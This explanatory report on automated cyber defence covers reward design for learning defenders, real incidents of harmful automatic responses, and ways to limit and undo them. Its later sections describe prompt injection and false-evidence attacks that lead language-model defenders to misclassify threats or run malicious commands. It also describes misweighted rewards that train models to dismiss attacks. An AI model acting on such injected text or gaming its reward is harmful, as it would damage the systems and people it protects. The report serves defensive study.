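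### Defenders that learn from a score

A few thresholds are enough when the order of actions is fixed, but researchers often use reinforcement learning when a program must choose among many actions on many machines. The program tries actions in a simulated network and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many attempts, a training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher total rewards more likely. The program learns the operator's priorities only through the reward, so a mistake in the reward can teach it to act against them.

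Much of this research uses the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions for autonomous defenders. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, which simulates a factory's network. The attacker starts with full control of one user's computer and tries to reach the operational server. At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can look for signs of intrusion, set up decoys, remove an attacker who has only partial control of a machine, or restore the machine to a clean state. Restoring works even against an attacker with full control, but it interrupts whatever the machine was doing.

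The defender starts with zero points and can only lose them:

| Event during a step | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker has full control of a user's or operational computer (not counting the first) | 0.1 for each |
| Attacker has full control of a server | 1 for each |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 |

*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) explains that the penalty for restoring a machine represents the disruption to the people who depend on it. The organisers tested each defender against two active attackers. They also included one that did nothing, to test whether the defender could recognise the absence of a threat.

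These penalties also imply break-even thresholds. The simulation deducts 1 point for restoring a server, whether or not an attacker controls it, and 1 point for every step a server remains compromised. With 50 steps left, and an attacker who would otherwise stay, restoring the server improves the expected score if the probability of compromise is above 2 percent. For a user's computer, the threshold is 20 percent. The defender therefore scores better by restoring servers on much weaker evidence than users' computers, since the penalty for restoring either is the same. In most companies, interrupting a server affects far more people, so a program could score very well in this simulation and still be dangerously quick to interrupt a real payment server.

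If the reward includes no penalty for disruption, C and the threshold are both zero, so any suspicion is enough to trigger a response. CSET gives the extreme example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system, which it could achieve by shutting them all down.

A badly weighted reward can also train a program to ignore attacks. Canale trained a small language model to review alarms. The model earned 1 point for dismissing a false alarm and half a point for sending an attack to a person, and lost 1 point for dismissing an attack. Under these weights, dismissing an alarm earns more points on average than sending it to a person whenever the probability of attack is below 40 percent. Before this training, the model wrongly dismissed 36 percent of alarms about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, it dismissed between 43 and 86 percent, depending on the run. Canale presents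 the weights only as a possible explanation, because making the penalty for dismissing attacks five times larger produced mixed results.

The fourth CAGE challenge penalises disruption more directly. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), it simulates ordinary users and deducts points when they cannot work, even if the defenders caused the problem by blocking a network or restoring a machine. But an audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), found that the scoring also deducts a point for every restoration, a penalty missing from the documentation's reward tables. One of the two reference defenders requested about 77 restorations per run and the other about 37. This penalty accounted for 40 of the 51 points between their scores, so someone comparing only the totals might conclude that one defender was much worse at stopping attackers when it mainly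 restored machines more often. The audit recommends publishing the number of restorations beside each score.

Simpler rewards may avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared detailed rewards, which penalised each compromised machine and sometimes certain actions by the defender, with sparse ones, such as a point for every step in which the attacker held no machines. To compare the resulting defenders fairly, it counted the machines that the attacker held at any moment, because standard scoring can miss a machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step.

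In the simpler of their two simulators, defenders trained with this sparse reward lost fewer machines on average than those trained with detailed rewards. Sparse rewards could also produce defenders that used disruptive actions sparingly, even without a penalty for using them. But another sparse reward, which penalised defenders only when every machine was lost, produced the worst defenders on average. The comparison score counted compromised machines but not interrupted users, so an operator would have to measure disruption separately.

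### From the simulator to a real network

A program trained in simulation learns what works in the simulator, so anything the simulator's designers left out affects what it learns. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that without simulated users, a defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. A network without users also has few unusual but harmless events, such as a large weekend backup, so the program gets little practice at leaving them alone.

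A program may learn to restore a whole machine because its simulator offers no milder action. CybORG, the simulator used for CAGE, lacks some of the actions available to human defenders, according to *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025). CSET found that early agents also performed poorly when the network or the attacker's tactics changed slightly. Their neural networks had a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and it was unclear how to add a new device without retraining.

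Researchers can narrow the gap between simulators and real networks with emulation, which runs real software on virtual machines. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes agents trained in a simulator and then tested on a virtual network with attackers and neutral users. Another program translates network events into the simulator's terms and turns the agent's decisions back into commands. A wrongly translated event could lead even a well-trained agent to isolate a healthy machine.

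Even moving a defender from simulation to emulation can reduce its success rate. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which the rate fell as low as 66 percent. It trains its own defender on what it calls an "operational network", which is also an emulation, with scripted users. Success there is better evidence than success in an abstract simulation, but it does not show how often the defender would interrupt real employees.

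Language models can remove the need to build a simulator by hand. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, trained one to read logs, propose several responses, predict the outcome of each and choose the one with the shortest expected recovery time. Its plans led to recovery up to 23 percent faster than those of leading general-purpose models. But its objective measures only recovery time, so a minute spent on a payment server counts the same as a minute spent on a spare laptop. The method also assumes that an incident has already happened, so it doesn't account for the disruption caused by responding to a false alarm.

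### Speed against mistakes in a simulated company

Canale measured the speed and mistakes of automatic containment in a two-day simulation of 73 attacks on his 200-person company. A language model classified each alarm as malicious, harmless or in need of review, with a confidence level. Canale compared human review of every alarm with an automatic policy. Under that policy, the defender immediately isolated the suspected account or machine if the model classified the alarm as malicious with at least 80 percent confidence, closed alarms classified as harmless, and sent the rest to a person.

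| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alarm | 32 of 73 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| Automatic at 80 percent confidence | 17 of 73 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

The automatic policy made 16 containments a day, of which two were wrongful. The wrongful ones included isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Canale also tried a stricter policy that required 95 percent confidence. It took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. The scored part of the simulation lasted a day and a half, so the first policy made about three mistakes and the stricter one about two. A difference of one mistake is weak evidence about which confidence level is better.

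Automation contained attacks faster but only about half as many. Much of the loss came from letting the model close alarms, because it dismissed real attacks as harmless. An operator could let the defender isolate machines when confidence is high and send every other alarm to a person. Canale did not test this combination. It should contain more attacks, but people would again have to do much of the work that automation had spared them. The two median times describe different sets of attacks, so they do not show how much faster automation was on the same attack.

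Canale simulated the reviewers as a delay based on working hours, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes that real reviewers make under pressure.

The results also depend on an unrealistic rate of 49 attacks a day. If a company had one attack a day and the same harmless activity, correct containments would fall from 14 a day to about 0.3, while wrongful ones would stay at two. Only about 12 percent of containments would be correct. At the costs assumed earlier, that accuracy would still justify isolating laptops, but not stopping payment servers.

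Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would affect little. He also recommends that a fixed policy, not the language model, set the limits on what the defender may do. Such limits are still uncommon in research. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, concludes that the field has built agents that can act before building agents with limited authority.

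### Setting the limits of automatic action

Before granting any authority, an operator should ask how much damage would occur before a person could respond. CSET notes that some tasks can stay at human speed, because copying large files takes time and some attackers move slowly to avoid detection. Suppose that only $1,000 of the laptop's $50,000 loss would occur before an analyst arrived. Automation would then save only $1,000, and the break-even threshold for acting without the analyst would rise from 1 to 33 percent. The threshold would fall again at night if nobody were on duty, so an operator might allow an automatic response at night that requires approval during the day.

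Graded responses let the defender act on moderate suspicions. Suppose that it can block the payment server's connections to unfamiliar addresses. This costs $2,000 if the activity is harmless and avoids $200,000 of loss if it is an attack, so blocking is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 1 percent. Stopping the server completely would avoid another $300,000 of loss in an attack but cost another $198,000 if the activity is harmless, so the threshold for that further step is 198,000 / 498,000, or about 40 percent. Without the milder response, the threshold for stopping the server would be 29 percent. A cheap first response therefore makes it reasonable to demand more evidence before a drastic one.

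A time limit further reduces the disruption a mistaken response can cause. If a block expires after ten minutes unless a person renews it, one made by mistake overnight will not last until staff arrive in the morning. An intruder can also wait ten minutes, so the alarm has to reach someone who can decide whether to renew the block before it expires.

The operator should also limit how many systems the defender may affect in a given period. With a limit of 20 isolations an hour, the software update that caused false alarms on 10,000 laptops would cost $10,000 in the first hour instead of $5 million. But ransomware can also spread to many machines at once, and isolating the twenty-first would have to wait for approval, so the defender should alert a person as soon as it reaches the limit. A company might set the limit higher for laptops than for servers, because laptops cost less to isolate.

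For some assets, a single mistake would do too much harm. CSET suggests matching the degree of autonomy to the complexity of an action and the impact of an error, and asks whether some actions should always require human authorisation. A hospital might list its laboratory server among the assets that the defender may never disconnect on its own. Intruders would be drawn to those assets if they were completely exempt, so the defender should still be able to call someone at once and take milder steps, such as blocking a single connection.

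Before turning on any automatic response, the operator can run a report-only trial like the one Microsoft advises for new blocking rules, with staff checking each proposed action. How long the trial needs to run depends on the response and on how often the defender proposes it. To be confident that fewer than 1 in 100 isolations are wrong, the operator needs about 300 proposals without a mistake, because a defender with a true error rate of 1 percent would achieve that only about 5 percent of the time. At the rate in Canale's simulation, 300 proposals would take 19 days, but at one a week they would take nearly six years.

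The break-even rule often requires less. Stopping the payment server is worthwhile if more than 29 percent of the proposals to stop it are right. Three correct proposals in a row would be fairly good evidence that the defender exceeds this rate, since a defender that was right only 29 percent of the time would get all three right about 2 percent of the time. All three could still come from one unusual week, so the operator should also check that they had different causes.

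An operator cannot learn what a defensive system's responses would do from a trial in which it takes no action. Isolating one server may cause others to fail, and the system may mistake those failures for a spreading attack. The operator can look for such effects by enabling one reversible response that causes little disruption on a small group of machines before allowing more disruptive ones. Most of the people CSET consulted saw partial autonomy as a necessary step before full autonomy.

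## Limiting and undoing the damage of a wrong response

Even a defender with well-chosen limits will sometimes act on a mistake. The damage depends on how many machines the mistake affects and how long the owner needs to repair them. In 2012, for example, a security company corrected a faulty detection rule in just over an hour, but some customers were still repairing their computers the following week.

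### An antivirus program that blocked its own repair

On 19 September 2012, the security company Sophos sent its customers a rule that classified many harmless software updaters, including Sophos's own, as malware under the name Shh/Updater-B.

The antivirus program could not "clean" these files, so it fell back on whatever second option the customer had chosen. *Sophos False Positive Warning* (2012), which reproduces the company's advice, gives a different repair for each option:

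| Customer's setting | What happened to a flagged file | Repair after getting the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deny access (the default) | It stayed in place but could not run | Clear the alerts |
| Deny access and move | It went to a quarantine folder | Copy it back by hand |
| Delete | It was gone | Reinstall the software |

The false alarms spread as fast as the update that caused them. The Register's *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware* quotes an administrator whose roughly 100 PCs each began sending him a virus warning every ten minutes from around 9.20 in the evening.

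Sophos issued a corrected rule that same evening, but the faulty rule had blocked the updater that PCs needed to receive it. Many companies used a central server to download rules for all their PCs, but this could also fail because the antivirus program flagged the files as the server unpacked them. The workaround quoted in AusCERT's *An issue has been identified in Sophos Anti-Virus* (2012) required administrators to delete the faulty rule from the server by hand, restart the antivirus service and download the correction. They then had to switch off file scanning on their PCs, update them, and switch scanning on again, which left the PCs without part of their protection in the meantime. *Sophos False Positive Warning* adds a safer alternative, exempting only Sophos's own folders from scanning.

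Another administrator told The Register that someone still had to visit every affected machine, because Sophos's central console could not take files out of quarantine. The repair was easier for a customer with a separate management tool. In *Anybody been bitten by the Sophos Shh/Updater-B false positive?*, delichty91 described using the tool to stop the Sophos services on each PC, remove the faulty rule, restore the quarantined files and restart the services. Getting this to work took about a day and a half.

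Sophos took about 70 minutes to release a correction, although the published times conflict. AusCERT's copy of the advice gives the time of the correction as 18.48 UTC, and the other copy gives 21.32. Berkeley Lab in California reported that the faulty rule arrived at 1.20 pm local time, or 20.20 UTC, so the earlier time cannot be right. The administrator's 9.20 pm is the same moment if he was in Britain. Liston (2012), in *Sophos detecting itself as SHH/Updater-B*, noted at 21.39 that updates seemed to be reaching customers, which also fits the later time.

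A comment under Liston's post describes the most serious consequences. The writer worked in IT at a medical facility that had set the program to move or delete suspect files. The program deleted the updaters for Adobe Flash, Java and other products from hundreds of PCs. It also deleted a file that the electronic health records application used to update itself, and without that file the application crashed whenever anyone opened it. The writer called this a threat to patient safety and said that no virus had caused as much disruption in 16 years.

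The comment is anonymous, but Sophos's later advice supports its account of the damage to other software. The company told customers who had chosen to move or delete files to check all their applications, according to a copy of the alert in *Sophos False Positives 9/19/2012* (2012). Some might appear to work but fail to update. An outdated copy of Flash would make a PC easier to attack, so the false alarm could have left it more exposed to real malware long after the warnings stopped.

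The rule had passed a 12-step test. iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error* quotes the company's explanation that an analyst had coded the rule wrongly, reviewers had missed the error, someone had misread the test results, and the test environments did not match. Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst* reports that Sophos promised to make updating more resilient and to quarantine files instead of deleting them, so that customers could recover them.

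### A precaution mistaken for a theft

Many organisations use Microsoft's Entra ID service to check who is logging in. Entra gives each user a refresh token, a piece of data that keeps them logged in without re-entering their password. On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been recording some users' actual tokens in its internal logs, which should have contained only information about the tokens. Anyone who obtained those logs might have been able to pose as the users, so Microsoft invalidated the tokens.

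The invalidation should only have made people log in again. But Entra treated Microsoft's own precaution as evidence of theft and generated alerts that these people's passwords or other credentials might have leaked. Many organisations automatically block users with such alerts, so people who needed to log in again could not.

The Microsoft Entra account lockouts showed signs of a false alarm. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) noted that the alerts affected even people who logged in without passwords. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) described an administrator with about half a dozen blocked accounts who could find no suspicious logins and little that the users had in common.

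The alerts came from a service that many organisations share, so they appeared in many places at once over the Easter weekend. Each repair only required the user to reset the password or an administrator to mark the user as safe. The delay came from working out what had happened. In Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an affected administrator reports that Microsoft's service health page showed no problem that morning. According to TechRadar, Microsoft told another customer that the cause was a regional outage, although nobody had reported one.

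Microsoft's notice probably gives the right hours for the alerts but the wrong day. It puts them between 04.00 and 09.00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the log published by Office 365 IT Pros shows the account's tokens being revoked at 05.01 UTC on Saturday 19 April. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) dates the start to the evening of 18 April, which could be the same moment, since it was still Friday evening on the American west coast.

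Field Effect told its customers to ignore alerts from the hours in Microsoft's notice and investigate any others. If the notice gave the wrong date by one day, anyone who followed this advice would have investigated Saturday's false alarms and ignored alerts about any real theft on Sunday morning.

### A defence that failed to switch off

On 30 July 2024, attackers launched a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack on Azure Front Door, a Microsoft network that carries web traffic to customers' services through nearly 200 sites. In a DDoS attack, many computers send so much traffic that genuine users cannot get through. Microsoft's protection service recognised the attack and routed traffic through its own systems. Microsoft reported in its preliminary review, reproduced in Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), that the flood lasted from 10.15 to 10.45 UTC and had little effect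 on customers.

The outage began at 11.45, an hour after the attack had ended, as the protection service was returning traffic to its normal route. At one European site, a power cut had disrupted the control system that sends commands to network equipment, so the route there did not change and traffic within Europe kept passing through the protection service. Microsoft says this would have been harmless on its own, but an unrelated configuration error was also sending traffic from outside Europe to the same place. The resulting congestion slowed or broke connections in several regions.

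The defender had identified the attack correctly and chosen a suitable response, but it could not end that response everywhere. *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a copy of Microsoft's timeline, records the repair. Staff noticed the problem within two minutes and confirmed the congestion at 12.55. Rerouting traffic solved most of the problem by 13.58. At 16.15, staff traced the remaining failures to a device that was still attracting traffic after the control system had sent it a command to stop. They sent the command again, but the device was unreachable, so they removed it from the network. Service returned to normal at 19.43, almost eight hours after the outage began.

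Microsoft first said that an error in its defences "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it", as quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft DDoS defence error amplifies attack impact on Azure services*. According to the later review, however, the attack had already ended when customers lost their connections, so the error could not have been amplifying it.

### A test attack that kept setting off the defender

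In the 2026 laboratory study by Prinos and Brush, Microsoft Defender repeatedly contained user accounts and cut short the authorised test attacks. The error spread from one test to the next through old alerts that nobody had cleared.

The researchers added a cleanup program that closed old alerts, released isolated machines and reset the risk scores. It could not release contained users, because Microsoft offered no way for another program to do so. Someone had to release them by hand in Defender's web portal. This was a nuisance in a laboratory with eight machines. If a false alarm led Defender to contain 2,000 employees and each release took a minute, one administrator would need more than 33 hours to release them all.

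Defender's behaviour also changed while its settings stayed the same. A test on 18 May produced 111 containment events, and one on 20 May produced 991. Prinos and Brush attribute the increase to changes in Defender's automatic layer, and new kinds of blocking did appear in the logs. But the researchers had not yet introduced the full cleanup between tests, so old alerts could explain part of the increase, as could differences in the test attacks from run to run. Whatever the cause, they could not have restored the earlier behaviour by reversing a settings change, because they had made none.

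### A crash without a false alarm

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 had a different cause. CrowdStrike sells endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. To keep up with new attacks, the company sends it new detection patterns without changing its program code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch dating from February. The company had introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because every earlier pattern of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the software never looked up the missing value. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value in that field. The program that checked new patterns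 approved it because it was also written to expect 21 values. When the software on customers' computers tried to look up the 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

More than 8 million Windows computers began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's software loads early in Windows startup, so restarting a computer could crash it again. The company soon corrected the file, and computers not already affected were safe, according to its *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*. But a computer that keeps crashing cannot be relied on to download a correction. The number of connected computers did not return to about 99 percent of its earlier level until 29 July.

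The software crashed while checking ordinary activity, without mistaking any of it for an attack. A higher alarm threshold would not have prevented this failure, and neither would a rule that a person must approve every containment. An operator who considers only false alarms will underestimate the risk of installing a defender, particularly one that runs in the kernel.

The failure does resemble Sophos's in other ways. Both companies tested their updates without finding the fault, and both had to send the correction to customers through software that the fault had disabled.

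### Limiting how far a mistake spreads

Staged release addresses the Sophos and CrowdStrike failures. The vendor first sends a new rule to a small group of computers, waits to see what happens, and then sends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike adopted this procedure after the crash, and now collects data at each stage and withdraws any rule that causes crashes or a surge of false alarms. Its customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules.

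The first group must be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects a share s of computers and the vendor picks n of them at random, the chance that the group contains no affected computer is

(1 − s)ⁿ

A fault that crashes nearly every computer would show up at once. But if a rule deletes a file that only one computer in 200 has, such as part of a health records application, a randomly chosen group of 100 computers would include none with that file about 61 percent of the time. For a group of 1,000, the figure is less than 1 percent. A vendor that tests new rules only on its own office computers might never find the problem, however many computers it has.

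Staged release also delays protection. If a release takes a day, the last customers wait a day for a rule that might stop a current attack. A vendor could reduce the harm from this delay by sending a new rule to everyone at once in a mode that only raises alarms, then allowing it to block or delete files for one group of customers at a time. That would have limited the damage from Sophos's rule, but it would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, because the software failed while reading the pattern, before it could block anything.

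Pausing a release can create a new problem when the pause ends. In September 2026, a pause on updates to some of Azure's network gateways expired, and many updates resumed in a short time. The surge helped overload a central control service, and some customers lost their connections, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Microsoft is changing the process so that paused updates also resume in stages.

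Staged release might not have prevented the Azure outage of 2024, which combined a power cut with an old configuration error. The fault at the European site did serious harm only because traffic from elsewhere was arriving there, so a boundary between regions would have helped. Microsoft has since added settings to stop a problem with DDoS protection in one region from spreading to others.

### Keeping a repair path open

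An operator needs a way of repairing the defender that the defender cannot block. Sophos's customers could not rely on the normal updater, but delichty91's separate management tool still worked. A company can prepare such a tool in advance, with permission to stop the defender's services, remove a rule and restore files. Deciding whose shutdown commands the defender should accept is a separate problem, which depends on recognising genuine operators.

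The repair path should be narrow, because attackers would also want to use it. If the defender never scans its own update folder, malware can hide there. A safer exemption would cover only files with the vendor's digital signature, which shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. This would still not protect customers from the vendor's own mistakes, such as the faulty rules that Sophos and CrowdStrike each released.

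Some repairs have to work without any connection. During the Azure incident of September 2026, some gateways could not fetch their settings from the overloaded control service. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last working settings from their own storage and reconnected. Security software could recover from a faulty update in the same way, by keeping its previous set of rules and returning to it after, say, two crashes in a row. An attacker who could cause crashes might use this to remove a new rule, so the software should alert the operator when it returns to an old set.

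The defender must also keep whatever it removes. If the medical facility's antivirus program had moved the health records file to a recoverable quarantine, staff could have put it back once they understood the problem. The application could still have been down for hours, but staff would not have needed to find or reinstall the file.

Administrators also need a way to log in during a false alarm, because they must log in to mark a user as safe in Entra. If false alerts had blocked every administrator in an organisation, nobody there could have unblocked the other users. An emergency account prevents this if the organisation exempts it from automatic blocking. Such an account would also be valuable to an intruder, so the organisation should store its credentials offline, use it only in emergencies and raise an alarm whenever anyone logs in with it. The account is useless if the login page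 or management portal is down. The 2024 outage affected the Azure portal itself, which is a reason to have another way to reach the most important controls.

### Making sure that a response ends

In the laboratory study, a time limit on user containment would have saved the researchers some of the manual work. But a time limit works only if the equipment carrying out the response can end it. In the Azure outage, the protection service was already ending its response, but the instruction to do so failed to take effect at one site.

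One solution is to store the time limit on the device that applies the block, so that the device can lift the block even if it loses contact with the control system. This suits a precautionary block on a laptop, but it would be dangerous on a machine that an intruder controls, because the intruder could cut the connection and wait for the block to expire. When there is strong evidence of an attack, the operator may prefer a block that stays until a person removes it, and an alarm if the device becomes unreachable. Microsoft chose to improve its monitoring so that staff learn when its DDoS protection is still handling traffic but no longer receiving commands.

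The defender should also check that normal service has returned. In the September 2026 gateway incident, Microsoft's system marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their settings. It then updated the backup gateways, which left some customers without a working gateway. A defender that releases isolated servers could make the same mistake if it counted a server as restored as soon as it was switched on.

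### Rehearsing the repair

Operators should practise undoing a response before they need to. Sophos's customers learned during the incident that the central console could not empty the quarantine, and Prinos and Brush found that their cleanup program could not release contained users. A rehearsal with ten machines would have revealed either limitation. It would also have shown how long the work took per machine, which the operator could multiply by the number of machines the defender is allowed to contain.

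A company could set a target time for undoing its defender's mistakes and judge the rehearsal against it. After two outages in October 2025, Microsoft aimed to be able to recover any or all Azure Front Door sites within about ten minutes, even in the worst case. If administrators can release 50 laptops in an hour and the company can tolerate an hour's disruption, the defender should not be able to isolate 500 at once without approval.

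Staff should also rehearse a case in which the automatic response is causing the symptoms. On 29 September 2026, a surge of traffic overloaded a service in Sweden that supports Microsoft's AI products. Its servers could no longer connect to their database, so they failed an automatic health check, which restarted them. This left fewer servers to handle the traffic, and those became overloaded too. Engineers added servers, processing power and memory without success. The service recovered almost six hours after the disruption began, and 18 minutes after engineers changed the health check so that it no longer depended on the database connection.

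The health check was not a security system, but an autonomous defender could create the same loop by misclassifying the effects of its own isolations as a spreading attack. Responders need to know how to suspend new containments while leaving detection running, so that they can see whether the apparent attack stops spreading.

### Recording which component acted

An operator has to know what caused a response before reversing it. The log at Office 365 IT Pros showed that a component called MACE Credential Revocation had acted on the blocked account, but not why. The component had appeared in the organisation's system only about a minute earlier, so a fault in the new software seemed a natural explanation. Microsoft later said that it had caused the false alerts by invalidating the tokens, which administrators could not have learned from their own records.

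Modern security products combine several automatic systems, which makes it harder to find the one responsible for a wrong block. In one of Prinos and Brush's trials, the logs recorded three blocks by rules that their test agent had set and 1,563 by Defender's automatic layer. An operator who saw only the total might have spent hours adjusting rules that had caused very little of the blocking. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Defender logs a rule at most once an hour for each process but logs every containment event from its automatic layer. Defender's logs also had no matching block for two of the 15 cases in which the testing tool recorded that something had stopped its programs from running.

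A useful record of an automated response would include the component that acted, the version of its rules, the evidence it used, the action it took and the command that reverses that action. It should also show whether the log omits repeated events. The time should come from the affected machine or account, so that administrators can identify the false alarms themselves if the vendor later gives the wrong date.

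## Preventing attackers from provoking the defence

Most of the false alarms described so far were accidents, but an outsider can also cause one on purpose. If a defender reliably blocks whatever looks hostile, an attacker can make a harmless party look hostile so that the defender blocks it. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants a competitor's web shop to reject its own customers' traffic as intrusions.

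The break-even rule becomes unreliable when an attacker can provoke false alarms, because the attacker then controls how often the defender is wrong. In the earlier payment server example, blocking an unfamiliar address cost $2,000 if the activity was harmless and saved $200,000 if it was an attack, so blocking was worthwhile when the probability of an attack was above about 1 percent. Suppose ten such alarms occur in a normal month and three are real. Blocking all ten addresses saves $600,000 and wastes $14,000. If an attacker provokes another 1,000 alarms, the waste rises to about $2 million, and only 0.3 percent of the alarms are real, which is below the break-even point. A trial in a normal month would not have revealed this problem.

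A limit on the number of blocks per hour would contain the disruption. But an attacker could use up the limit by provoking alarms and then begin the real intrusion, which the system could not block until a person approved it.

### Forged origins

Many defenders block the address an attack seems to come from. Barreno and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who sends intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer, so that the defender blocks that computer. They found few attacks of this general kind on detectors that learn, and suspected that there are usually easier ways to disrupt a service.

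An attacker can forge the return address on an internet message because the sender fills it in and the networks that carry the message do not always check it. Replies go to the forged address, so the attacker normally cannot hold a two-way exchange. A defensive system can therefore wait for a completed exchange before it blocks an address. This precaution fails if the attacker relays the attack through somebody else's computer. It also does not protect people who share an address with a real attacker, as thousands of a mobile network's customers may do.

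Attackers can also provoke account lockouts. If a company locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out by deliberately entering wrong passwords. The company can make this harder by slowing down further attempts instead of locking the account, or by requiring extra proof of identity only from unfamiliar devices.

### Defenders that write their own rules

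An attacker who forges the origin of a request usually gets only one address blocked. Attackers can do more damage to a defensive system that writes its own detection rules, because a bad rule may block everybody's requests. Chung and Mok (2006) named this the "allergy attack" in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*. They studied systems that automatically write new signatures to stop worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. An attacker could manipulate such a system into filtering out normal traffic.

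One of their targets was Autograph. Barreno and colleagues explain that this system looks for computers that behave as if they were infected, then studies their traffic and infers rules for blocking it. The attacker makes a computer behave like an infected one and send traffic that resembles legitimate requests for a particular service. Autograph learns a rule from this traffic that also blocks the legitimate requests. The rule can keep blocking them after the attacker has left, and blocking the attacker's computer would not remove the rule.

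A strict accuracy target makes a learning system easier to spoil. Let ε be the highest error rate the owner will accept, and β the share of training examples that an attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues cite a proof from 1993 that the attacker can, in general, prevent the system from reliably meeting the target if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target of 1 percent, the attacker needs just under 1 percent of the examples. Axelsson wanted a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, and for that target about ten examples in a million would be enough. The proof covers the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the examples perfectly, so a real attacker would usually need more.

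Barreno and colleagues propose testing each example before the system learns from it. The owner trains one version of the detector with the example and one without, then compares them on records already known to be hostile or harmless. If the example causes substantially more errors, the owner discards it. The test needs records that resemble current traffic, and a newly published web page has no records of earlier visits. Running each new rule in report-only mode would catch some of the remaining mistakes, though it would delay protection against a fast worm.

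### Text that outsiders write and models read

Defenders built on language models read logs, and almost every log contains some text written by outsiders. When somebody requests a web page or tries to log in, the system records some of the text they sent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats monitoring data as a channel that an adversary can write to. Attackers can use this channel for prompt injection without a password or access to the defender.

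In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested several precautions on GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model. They added injected text to synthetic records of attacks and asked the model to classify the records, summarise them or recommend a response. The table gives the share of injections that succeeded, averaged over four kinds of injected text and the three tasks.

| Precaution | Injections that succeeded |
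|---|---|
| None | 26.6% |
| Marking log data as untrusted | 17.3% |
| Marking it and removing suspicious phrases | 13.2% |
| Marking it and limiting the model to fixed outputs | 11.8% |

The averages combine very different results. One kind of injection corrupted 96 percent of summaries without precautions and still corrupted 38 percent when the model had to use fixed outputs. In classification, the most effective kind succeeded 15 percent of the time when the only precaution was marking the data as untrusted, but 33 percent when the outputs were also limited. A fixed set of answers restricts what the model can write, but the injected text can still influence which answer it chooses.

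These injections were meant to make attacks look harmless rather than to provoke a response. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, came closer to provocation by inducing agents to damage the systems they managed. The agents diagnosed and repaired faults in computer systems, a job close to a defender's. The simulated attacker could use only the public side of each system and knew nothing about its internal workings. The agent proposed the harmful repair the attacker wanted in 90 percent of 180 trials, which covered three applications, two agent designs and two language models.

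In a comparison on one of these set-ups, ordinary injected instructions all failed, and the agent recognised about half of them as malicious. The successful attacks gave the agent false evidence about what had gone wrong, and it drew the harmful conclusion itself. False evidence also consistently evaded three existing prompt-injection detectors. A model that has learned to ignore commands in its data may therefore still act on a false report, because its job is to act on reports.

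Pasquini and colleagues blocked the attacks by finding every field in the monitoring data that outsiders could influence and removing its contents before the agents read the data. The agents performed as well as before, because text typed by users seldom helps to diagnose a fault. This method is less likely to suit security work, where the text of a malicious request may be the best evidence of an attack and a defender that never read it would miss attacks. The method also protects only the fields that the search finds.

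Attackers can inject text into files as well as into logs. Researchers at the AI Now Institute asked AI agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted code for security problems, a use that AI companies advertise. Text planted in the code led the agents to run malicious commands on the user's computer, and the existing safeguards did not prevent it. The institute concludes that the flaw lies in how language models work and advises against using such agents in cyber defence at all. Its demonstration proves that the attack is possible, but it does not establish how often the attack would succeed or rule out a safeguard that could contain it. The institute also doubts that human approval is enough, because people who must approve many requests under time pressure tend to stop examining them.

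### A short list of permitted actions

If a model cannot reliably separate evidence from manipulation, the operator can limit what a manipulated model can do. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the model never writes a command. It chooses an action from a short list and supplies the target, such as an address or a username. It can block an address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a prewritten script.

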